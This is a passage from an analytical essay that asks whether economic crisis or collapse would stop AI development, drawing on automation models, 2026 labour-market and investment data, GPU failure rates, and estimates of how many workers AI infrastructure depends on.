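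*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and Guillermo LaGarda (2026), models an economy that shrinks because people save less. The model dates from a 2015 working paper written with Jeffrey Sachs. In it, programmers write code that lasts for years and competes with code written later. If a company needs 1,000 programs and each lasts one year, programmers must write 1,000 a year. If each lasts ten years, they eventually need to write only 100 a year. Longer-lasting code is more valuable, so programmers earn more at first, but later there is too little work for them. Young people then earn less and save less, which leaves less money for new buildings and machines.

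In the 2026 version, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls by about 11 per cent from that peak, ending 4.2 per cent below its starting level. The fall is slow because it comes through what people save over their lives, not through a sudden loss of customers. It also depends on the model's assumption that young workers pay for new investment out of their wages, while older people live off the existing capital they own. If wealthy owners reinvested their profits, as Binder expects in an automated economy, the shortage of capital might never develop.

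In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens to wages when automation outpaces investment. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and ten kinds of task, each of which needs ten people. If AI takes over five kinds, all 100 workers have to compete for the other five. With enough new machines to double production, those five need all 100 workers and wages can hold up. If investment lags, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, so wages fall even though AI still cannot do everything.

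Output does not have to shrink in their account. Production and profits can rise while wages fall, so people who live on wages alone can get poorer even as the economy as a whole gets richer. Faster investment helps workers until AI can do every task.

Automation could also shrink the economy by leaving it short of experienced workers. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which junior jobs prepare people for senior ones. If AI takes over junior work in this model, people have to wait longer for their careers to pay off, so fewer choose careers that require experience. When AI is only slightly cheaper than the junior staff it replaces, the resulting shortage of experienced workers outweighs the savings, and output falls in the long run.

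### The memo from 2028

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research drew wide attention to the idea of an AI slump with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The memo looks back from an imagined June 2028 and is presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, American share prices have fallen 38 per cent from a peak in October 2026, and labour's share of output has dropped from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent. Citrini chose these numbers for a story, so they are not evidence of how likely such a slump is.

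The memo uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. Chen later defined it as the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of total wages. This measures a real change in who receives income, but the output is real too. Somebody owns the company that sold it, and the effect on demand depends on what the owner does with the money.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that companies would adopt AI more slowly, and that computing would become more expensive as they used more of it. At some price, employing a person would be cheaper again. This limit holds while data centres are scarce, but it weakens as companies build more of them and AI needs less computing per task.

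Jobs can also disappear rapidly while the economy grows rapidly. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published a scenario in which the American economy grows by 15 per cent a year, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* In it, nearly one knowledge worker in five is out of work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. With that smaller share, the economy would have to grow by a third to keep total wages at their old level, which would take a little over two years at 15 per cent a year. Many people could still be much poorer, depending on who receives the wages.

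### Which objections the models answer

Critics of these stories often argue that owners will spend their profits, prices will fall, people will find new work, governments will help, or firms will adopt AI slowly. *The AI Layoff Trap* and Chen's stress test already address some of these objections.

| Objection | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Owners spend their profits | An extension includes this, and it reduces the excess | Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do |
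| Prices fall | They fall, but customers' gains do not count | Chen discusses this and assumes that lost wages matter more |
| AI creates new work | Only as income that laid-off workers recover | New work can outweigh the losses |
| Governments support people | A universal payment does not slow automation, but targeted benefits do reduce the excess | Large enough transfers keep up spending |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Some jobs are harder to automate, but the model has no timeline | Adoption is slow, then fast, then levels off |

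Lower prices help less if people are in debt. If someone's pay and her grocery bill both fall by 10 per cent, she can still afford the groceries, but her mortgage payment stays the same. Chen also expects AI to do little to lower the cost of housing, healthcare and education, on which families spend much of their income.

Neither model accounts for how investment would respond, which is a serious gap. Owners who do not spend their profits on restaurant meals might use them to build data centres, which would create work for electricians. According to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026), American data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both cut jobs in 2025.

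Some of that spending leaves the country. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Obama, estimates that about 75 per cent of American data-centre investment goes on imports. American office workers could therefore lose income while factories in Taiwan and South Korea gain orders. This moves demand between countries without reducing the world total.

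A central bank can also respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for a house or a factory. *The AI Layoff Trap* leaves out this response because its model has no interest rates. Chen uses the equation MV = PY, where M is the amount of money, V is how often people spend it, and PY is the value of output. A central bank could in principle offset a fall in V by raising M. However, cheaper loans do little for someone without a job, and a firm might borrow to buy more AI.

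The most direct remedy is for governments to give money to the people who have lost it, although falling tax revenue would make this harder. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (July 2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how faster growth, lost jobs and a larger share of income for capital would affect American federal debt. They think AI will probably change the economy a great deal, but that the nature, timing and size of the change are highly uncertain.

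Retraining has support among economists, but they expect modest results. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they predicted that if AI advanced rapidly, retraining would bring roughly 2.76 million more Americans into the labour force and add 0.2 percentage points to growth. That would help many families but would not make up for losing one knowledge job in five.

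### What the job figures show

The clearest sign of AI in the job market is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement of workers.

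The gap can grow because exposed jobs disappear or because other jobs increase, so 19 per cent doesn't mean that AI has put a fifth of these young people out of work. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom could also explain part of the gap. But it fits the pattern that worries Asriyan and colleagues, in which junior jobs go first.

It also fits Chen's prediction that firms would stop hiring before they began to lay people off. Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026) reports that the bank Wells Fargo had about 8 per cent fewer staff than a year earlier, and that its chief executive had called attrition (not replacing people who leave) "our friend". Layoff figures don't count the graduates who would once have got those jobs.

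Companies are attributing more layoffs to AI, but the number is still small. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 121,400 announced job cuts for which companies cited AI between January and the autumn of 2026, up from 54,800 in all of 2025. American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, about 1 per cent of their staff, so the AI total for most of the year equals about 8 per cent of one month's layoffs. The true number could be higher if companies hide the role of AI, or lower if they use it as an excuse.

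Studies of the whole job market have found little disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. That result is more than a year old, but official figures since then do not show mass unemployment either.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). New data lowered the September and October totals by 78,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 per cent, from 4.5 per cent a year before. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that 6.9 million people were unemployed, down from 7.8 million.

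The low unemployment rate makes the job market look stronger than it is. The labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 1.04 million over the year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). Unemployment fell by 0.9 million, so the number of people in work barely changed. Economists attribute the smaller labour force mainly to retirement and tighter immigration. If many people had stopped looking for work because AI had taken their jobs, the number outside the labour force who say they want work would probably have risen, but it fell by 547,000 in November.

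People who do lose their jobs are having trouble finding new ones. About 28 per cent of unemployed Americans have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. According to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), a second-hand account, the job site Indeed says this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Infokava also reports that consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October. Average hourly pay rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, so a typical hour's pay probably bought slightly less than a year earlier.

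Rising prices suggest that automation has not yet left the economy short of customers. Firms usually cut prices when they cannot sell their goods, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would be lowering interest rates if demand were too weak. At the start of December, investors expected it to raise them. But the war in Iran has pushed up petrol prices, so overall prices could be rising even if demand for other things is somewhat weak.

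A recession could quickly worsen job losses from AI. Furman fears that companies would use one to lay off people whose work AI can do, and would not rehire them when sales recovered. The reassuring figures of 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to the next downturn.

### What kind of crisis would this be?

The worst outcome in the demand models is a slump. Unemployment in the Citrini memo is 10.2 per cent, slightly above the 10 per cent peak in America after the financial crisis, in October 2009. Millions of people lost their jobs in that crisis and many of them lost their homes, but power companies kept supplying electricity and chip makers kept improving their products. *Robots Are Us* describes a slower decline, and Korinek and Suh describe falling wages in an economy that may still be growing.

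None of these models includes a power station that closes because its customers cannot pay, or a chip factory that cannot buy a spare part, so they support the first of the five claims in the collapse scenario much better than the second. A slump would become a stall only if investors stopped paying for new chips and AI systems for many years. A collapse would require payments, repairs or public order to fail over much of the world, and falling consumer spending does not explain how that would happen.

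The models do make different predictions that economists could check.

| Account | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Mass layoffs and falling profits together, mainly in industries with many competitors |
| Chen | Falling spending and rising mortgage defaults among well-paid office workers |
| *Robots Are Us* | Lower pay for young workers, then less saving and investment |
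| Korinek and Suh | Lower wages while output, profits and investment rise |

Labour's share of income can help show whether firms are adopting AI, but not whether workers have less to spend. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in that share the most reliable sign that firms are adopting AI agents. But the share could fall even if workers had no less to spend, because profits could rise faster than wages. Total wages after inflation would show whether wages had dropped.

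Profits in a crowded business such as customer support would be especially useful evidence about the layoff trap. If hundreds of support companies replaced their staff with AI and grew more profitable, the layoffs would not have taken away the companies' customers. If profits fell, cheaper AI might have driven down the price of support. The layoff trap would be the better explanation only if sales also fell where the laid-off workers shopped.

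## How much human work AI infrastructure still needs

If everyone in the AI supply chain stopped going to work tomorrow, its parts would fail at very different speeds. Data centres already have their chips, so closing a quartz mine would not affect them for months. An unstaffed grid control room could lead to a blackout the same day. The time available to recover therefore depends on which workers are missing and how long the equipment can run without them.

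### From the mine to the finished chip

Cotra's account of the chain begins with very pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Manufacturers use it mainly for crucibles, the bowls in which they melt silicon, because an ordinary bowl would contaminate the melt. Machines do the heavy work of digging out the rock and crushing, washing and purifying it, but miners and plant operators supervise them and clear jams. Quartz doesn't spoil, and the chip industry needs little of it by weight, so companies can store months of supply.

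Copper and aluminium come from many countries, but gallium, used in some electronics, comes almost entirely from China. Mining is already partly automated. At some iron ore mines in Western Australia, driverless lorries carry the ore while staff monitor them from Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away, but mechanics still have to go to the mine to change a tyre.

Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the world's silicon wafers. Computers control the furnaces that pull large single crystals from molten silicon, and machines saw the crystals into wafers and polish them. Workers load the furnaces, replace the crucibles and deal with faults. Chip makers usually keep enough wafers to last weeks or months.

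Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines, which have more than 100,000 parts each, print wafers without anyone touching them, but ASML keeps engineers near its customers' factories to adjust and repair them. Each machine costs well over $100 million, so chip makers don't keep spares.

Inside the chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers from one machine to the next. Each wafer takes about three months to go through hundreds of steps. The staff mostly maintain the machines, supply chemicals, and work out why too many chips are faulty. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 estimate that TSMC made 92 per cent of logic chips (the kind that calculate) of the ten-nanometre generation or newer. TSMC has since also begun making advanced chips in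 Arizona.

AI processors also need fast memory, which comes from only three large suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A long strike in South Korea could therefore hold up new AI hardware even if every factory in Taiwan were running.

Martin and colleagues ran an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives had to respond to a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan. Some participants suggested stockpiling or recycling chips, but Martin and colleagues thought neither was likely to work. For AI, though, existing data centres are a kind of stockpile, as long as they have electricity and cooling.

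### Electricity and cooling

A grid must always produce as much electricity as its customers are using. Automatic controls make the small adjustments, and human operators deal with emergencies. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes a winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, raising demand for heating and disabling power stations. Operators had to disconnect customers, but before they had disconnected enough, the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, power stations would have begun to shut down automatically, and the whole grid could have gone dark. An unattended grid might run for days in mild weather, but without operators to disconnect customers, the Texas grid would have failed that night.

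Power stations also need people for routine work. National Geographic imagined a zombie attack and concluded that the American electricity system would quickly stop without its operators. A columnist at The Straight Dope considered the same question but found it hard to give firm numbers because power stations differ so much in type, age and control systems.

Power stations would run out of fuel at different times. Gas power stations usually store little gas, so they depend on the crews who keep the pipelines running. Coal plants often have enough coal for weeks, but someone has to move it from the heap to the conveyor belt. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more on one load of fuel, but many faults will shut it down automatically, and people then have to restart it. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel deliveries. According to National Geographic, microgrids have the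 best chance of survival. These small local networks combine solar or wind power with batteries and automatic controls.

When grid power fails, most data centres can run on batteries for minutes and then on diesel generators for perhaps a day or two before they need a fuel delivery.

Cooling is even more urgent. Nearly all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, so if the pumps stop, a densely packed AI server can overheat within minutes and shut down. The pumps normally run by themselves, but technicians have to clean filters, treat the water and fix leaks. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which covers the French supercomputer Jean Zay, assumes that cooling systems last 20 years and power equipment 25. Those lifetimes depend on regular maintenance.

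The table gives rough estimates of how long each layer would run if all its workers left at once. No one has tested this by leaving a national grid unattended.

| Layer | Time until serious trouble | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Hours to days | Blackouts, sooner in bad weather |
| Fuel for power stations | Days for gas, days to weeks for coal, over a year for nuclear | Power stations shut down |
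| Data centre's own generators | One or two days after a blackout | Servers switch off |
| Cooling | Minutes if pumps stop, weeks or months if they only lack maintenance | Servers overheat and switch off |
| Server repair | Days for training large models, months or years for running existing ones | Computing capacity shrinks |
| Chip factories | Hours to days | No new chips, but existing ones keep working |
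| Wafers and quartz | Weeks to months | Chip factories run out of materials |

A total walkout would therefore stop most AI within days, long before its chips wore out. But in a collapse, a few guarded data centres with their own power might keep running long enough for chip wear to matter.

### How long processors last

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that they last about five to seven years. Others have claimed that a heavily used GPU lasts three years at most. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced that claim to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed engineer at Google. He points out that Google has reported eight-year-old AI chips still in constant use. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired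 a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

The best long-term record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs. About 22 per cent of them failed. The first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer in 1,127 GPUs and a serious memory error in 3,093. That is roughly 3 per cent a year over Titan's nearly seven years. GPUs near the top of each cabinet, where the cooling air arrived last, failed more often.

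*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same supercomputer to support a much higher failure rate of 0.3 a year. It starts from a finding that Titan's GPUs ran for about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, nearly nine in ten would have failed by the end, which doesn't fit the count in *SSH-Net*. A likely explanation is that the 2.8-year average leaves out the many GPUs that never failed.

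Old GPUs can still run modern AI. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) built a system from 128 second-hand GPUs of a model released in 2018 and ran language models on it for a year. They tested the GPUs first, rejected the weak ones and kept about 10 per cent more than they needed. The old hardware used much more electricity for each word it produced, which would be a serious drawback for a site that had to generate its own power.

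Companies often replace GPUs that still work. According to Fortune (2026), an Nvidia H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an old one may no longer earn enough to cover its power and cooling. If the chip factories closed, owners would have nothing newer to buy and good reason to keep old GPUs running until they broke.

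### Who restarts a broken server?

A server can be out of use even when its chips work. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent in IBM's AI systems, where the vendor must repair many of the faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 32,000 of Meta's GPUs was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions.

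The next table shows how much equipment would still work if nobody repaired anything. It treats every recorded failure or interruption as permanent, so it exaggerates the losses.

| Source of the failure rate | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, about 3% a year | 97% | 91% | 83% |
| *GATE*, 0.3 failures per GPU a year | 74% | 41% | 17% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 78% | 48% | 23% |
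| IBM, 5% a month | 54% | 16% | 2% |
| Meta, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 43% | 8% | Under 1% |

The Meta row is much too pessimistic, because software can fix many interruptions by restarting the job. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of large training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in which 22.7 per cent of failures cleared after a restart on the same hardware. In a study of a 256-GPU system, the figure was 73 per cent. But the Titan row may be too optimistic for today's equipment. *Leto* also cites evidence that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, possibly because they have more memory.

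*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but that was with engineers there to reset them and replace bad parts. One fault put a server out of action for 23 hours. Another, a memory error, lasted 17 days because no alarm had prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

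Automation already handles some of this work. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a system with 63 servers, three of them spares, that had 17 failures in 55 days. Software that retried failed training jobs about every 11 minutes got four of 12 (33 per cent) running again, compared with 12.5 per cent for manual recovery. But the software could not repair a server that stayed broken. If each of the 17 failures had permanently disabled a different server, the system would have run out of spares in about ten days.

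Some faults need a person to investigate them. At Meta, automation removed most bad servers, but a few produced wrong results without crashing. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, and engineers took from several hours to several days to find the cause.

These failures would stop the training of new models well before they stopped existing models from running. Training usually needs every GPU in a group to work at the same time, and a group of 100,000 has a failure about every 18 minutes. If each restart takes ten minutes, only eight of those 18 minutes are useful. Salpekar and colleagues raised the useful share from 44 to 80 per cent by letting most of the group continue while the software restarted the rest. Running a finished model takes far fewer GPUs, so a data centre that had lost half its servers could still answer about half as many questions. Without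 repair crews, a guarded data centre might keep existing models running for years but be unable to train better ones.

AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last five to seven years, which is reasonable for a data centre with technicians, though many would last longer. An unstaffed data centre would lose capacity sooner, mainly because nobody would be there to reset servers and replace failed parts.

### The 2021 chip shortage and the Spruce Pine flood

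Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled orders for chips, and chip makers gave the factory time to companies making laptops and other electronics. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait, unable to finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips worth a few dollars each. Martin and colleagues cite a forecast that the shortage would cost the industry $210 billion in revenue in 2021.

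The Texas storm made the shortage worse. The power cuts lasted only days, but Samsung's chip factory in Austin needed more than a month to return to normal. After a power cut, a chip factory's machines need cleaning and careful adjustment before production can resume, and the half-finished wafers may be ruined.

The shortage is only a mild test of the collapse scenario. It delayed cars, but chip makers still had their staff, and the most advanced processors kept improving. Losing Taiwan's chip output would be much worse. Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace it, even on optimistic assumptions about equipment, permits and workers. Participants in their exercise underestimated how hard it would be to find people who could run the new factories.

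Hurricane Helene flooded the town of Spruce Pine in late September 2024 and halted its quartz mines, which led to predictions of a worldwide chip shortage. About two weeks later, Hutcheson reported in *Chip Wars* that the effect on semiconductor markets had been "virtually non-existent". Sibelco, one of the two main producers, had restarted its plant and sent out its first shipments.

Hutcheson was judging his own prediction, and he wrote before a shortage could have spread through the supply chain. Manufacturers had stocks of quartz and crucibles, and the mines reopened before those ran out. So the flood shows that the chain can survive losing an important supplier for a few weeks, but it provides little evidence about a two-year interruption. The recovery also depended on people who cleared the roads, restored the electricity and restarted the plant, and those people might not be available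 in a collapse.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with undamaged machines and plenty of materials, new workers might be unable to make chips. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and never write down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

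AI Impacts makes a similar point about robots. Most people have hands that could do every job in a chip factory, but they would still have to learn the work, and so would a robot with excellent hands. The group also notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

Cotra's first reply is that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work of an expert in Taiwan would be so profitable. But if a collapse came early, say in 2029, AI would have learned only the jobs that companies had automated by then. Chip makers also guard their methods closely, so the knowledge might be available only in one company's systems.

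Her other reply is that AI could learn by trial and error, as with unfamiliar repairs, but experiments in a chip factory can be slow. If AI had to finish a wafer before judging each attempt, it would get about four attempts a year. It could speed this up by testing many wafers at once and checking each step separately. But it would still need a working factory, with electricity, chemicals and spare parts, which a collapse might have cut off.

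Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than the collapse scenario, in which most engineers would still be alive. An engineer who had spent a year farming could probably return to her old machine. The skills would disappear more slowly, as people retired without training replacements.

### How many people does it take?

Nobody has counted the workers that AI needs. Cotra guesses tens of millions but gives no calculation. Lee also suggests tens of millions, but for a future society in which AI directs people through earpieces. He later says he does not know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

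The science fiction writer Charles Stross has estimated that maintaining modern technology takes between 100 million and one billion people, a range quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* He reached the upper figure by adding the populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial parts of China. He based the lower figure on specialised jobs. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people. A field with 500 experts would have to train 20 new ones a year to replace those who left, and would also need teachers and extra trainees.

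That example also shows roughly how fast skills would fade. If training stopped and 20 of the 500 experts left each year, half would be gone in about 12 years.

In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, John Q (2025) notes that in the second half of the twentieth century the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980. He estimates that 600 million people would be enough today: 400 million in the United States, 100 million abroad who make its imports, and another 100 million who supply those workers. The American population is closer to 340 million, which would reduce his total to about 540 million. One reader thought that, with enough automation, a million people or fewer could sustain civilisation, but did not show how.

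Stross and John Q count whole populations, including children and retired people, while Cotra counts the people AI needs. If about half of a population works, Stross's range represents 50 million to 500 million workers. Many of them do jobs AI could manage without, such as flying people on holiday. But the people who maintain AI need food, doctors and schools. If every ten workers in the AI supply chain needed another ten to support them, counting only the supply chain would miss half the total. Cotra's estimate of tens of millions is therefore compatible with Stross's range, although neither figure confirms the other.

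### From 30 million workers to a thousand

Cotra suggests that as few as a thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did almost all the physical work. The table shows how quickly the number would have to fall over ten years if it started at 30 million, a figure chosen only to represent "tens of millions".

| Workers still needed after ten years | Number of halvings | Time for each halving |
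|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.9 | 24 months |
| 100,000 | 8.2 | 15 months |
| 10,000 | 11.6 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 8 months |

Getting down to 1,000 takes about 15 halvings, or one roughly every eight months. Farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to about 2 per cent in 2000, a little more than four halvings. Software can spread much faster than tractors did, but many of these workers do physical jobs such as mending cables, driving lorries and maintaining mines.

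The calculation also leaves out any growth in AI infrastructure. If the amount of infrastructure increased tenfold over those ten years, each remaining worker would have to support 300,000 times as much as a worker does today. That would take about 18 doublings, or one every six to seven months. Even cutting the workforce to 1,000 would not be enough to meet Cotra's ten-year forecast, which is for AI that needs no human workers.

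The number of workers needed could drop suddenly if general-purpose robots arrived, as Cotra expects, or level off at several million if Lee is right about the last few per cent of each job.

### What a yearly count would measure

Cotra wants a repeated count, which would start with how automated TSMC and power generation are today and cover machines and power stations as well as workers. Her central question is how many people could drop dead without affecting AI.

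Researchers would first have to decide whom to count. Suppose a power station employs 100 people and sends 5 per cent of its electricity to data centres. Counting workers in proportion to electricity gives five, but the station might not run with so few. Counting all 100 would also be misleading if the data centres could get their electricity elsewhere. For the collapse scenario, it would be more useful to estimate how many people the smallest workable version of the chain would need if every non-essential customer were cut off.

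They could also record how long each site can run before someone has to step in. This would be easier to find in a factory's maintenance logs than by interviewing its suppliers. If a chip factory went from needing a repair crew every few hours to every few weeks, AI would have become less dependent on people, even if the company had not yet cut its staff.

A single total could obscure which workers matter most. If the total fell from 30 million to three million but repairing the lithography machines still required the same 500 specialists, losing them could stop chip production just as before. A useful count would list such specialists separately, with where they work and how long it takes to train a replacement.

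## Would an economic or political crisis stop AI development?

AI development could stop if nobody paid for new machines, even with every specialist who maintains AI's machines still at work. A crisis could interrupt AI in three increasingly serious ways. Investors could stop funding data centres, components such as chips could stop arriving, or basic services such as electricity could fail.

| What fails | Training new models | Running existing models |
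|---|---|---|
| Investment | Continues on existing chips, but larger projects have to wait | Continues while customers cover the running costs |
| Supply of components | Continues for a time, then shrinks as chips and other parts break | Continues for years at sites with technicians |
| Basic services | Stops within days at most sites | Stops within days, except at guarded sites with their own power |

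Investors can return within months, whereas replacing Taiwan's advanced chip factories would take years.

A fall in investment does not immediately reduce the world's computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that data centres hold 100 units of computing power, gain 60 new units a year and lose 10 to wear. If investment halved, they would gain 30 and lose 10, so the total would still grow by 20 per cent. Investment would have to fall by five-sixths to stop the growth. Slower growth would still hold back training, because AI companies have improved their models partly by using much more computing power for each generation.

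Existing models can keep running after a data centre's owner goes bankrupt. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a data centre and owes its lenders $250 million a year. Running the site costs another $100 million a year, but customers pay only $200 million, so the company fails. A buyer who takes over the site for $300 million, without the old debt, makes $100 million a year and recovers the purchase price in three years.

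### The investment boom and the November sell-off

In November 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the world economy was "standing on one leg", which was AI. She warned that a sudden pullback in AI spending could weaken growth and cause financial instability, according to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026).

The four biggest American cloud companies are on course to spend about $730 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027, according to a brokerage note in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Trend's *AI emerges as key driver of global economic growth, IMF chief says* (2026) reports that AI-related goods make up more than 10 per cent of world trade in goods.

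It is hard to tell how much of this money is debt, because company accounts do not show many of the obligations as debt. A cloud company might promise to rent a data centre for years, and the owner then borrows against that promise. Under American rules, the cloud company does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre is in use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) counted more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of eight companies. The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

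Circular financing makes the finances even harder to judge. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales before the AI company has any customers. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a large buyer.

Georgieva put circular deals at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 deals since 2023. It found about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, given in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. The two-thirds figure applies only to circular deals, not to AI investment as a whole.

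Georgieva described market movements as orderly on 16 November. Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10 per cent that same week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. On 19 November she still saw no major correction but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

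According to the brokerage note of 27 November, South Korea's main share index was 48.5 per cent below its 2026 peak and an index of American chip companies was 40.1 per cent below. The broader S&P 500 had fallen only 8.1 per cent. On 1 December, Faridi (2026) reported in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* that the S&P 500 had entered a correction, which usually means a fall of at least 10 per cent.

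Higher borrowing costs can stop companies from building more data centres, although lower share prices do not close existing ones. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose to almost 18 per cent. At that rate, borrowing $10 billion would cost $1.8 billion a year in interest. A year earlier, investors had accepted 6.58 per cent on bonds for a Meta data centre in Louisiana, which would be $658 million a year on the same sum, although lending to Meta's project was much less risky.

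AI companies still have customers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. Revenue at the memory maker SK Hynix rose 328 per cent, while its shares fell about 65 per cent from their peak. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributes the slower construction to borrowing costs and a shortage of electricity, not weak demand. But some of that demand is circular, and the brokerage saw OpenAI's smaller, cheaper funding round in November as an early sign that outside investors were becoming reluctant.

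The IMF's adverse scenario is mild compared with a collapse. UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* reports that, in this scenario, American shares lose 20 per cent in 2026 and world output is 1.1 per cent below the forecast by 2028. That shortfall is about four months of growth at the IMF's expected rate of 3.1 per cent a year.

A financial crisis would be more dangerous if it stopped banks from handling payments. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that euro area banks are well placed to absorb shocks, though losses at investment funds and other lenders could spread to them. Vamvakidis and Wu report that, in a severe global stress test, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. A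 bank below that minimum can still process payments, and governments have usually rescued large banks before payments stopped.

### A failed boom and a successful technology

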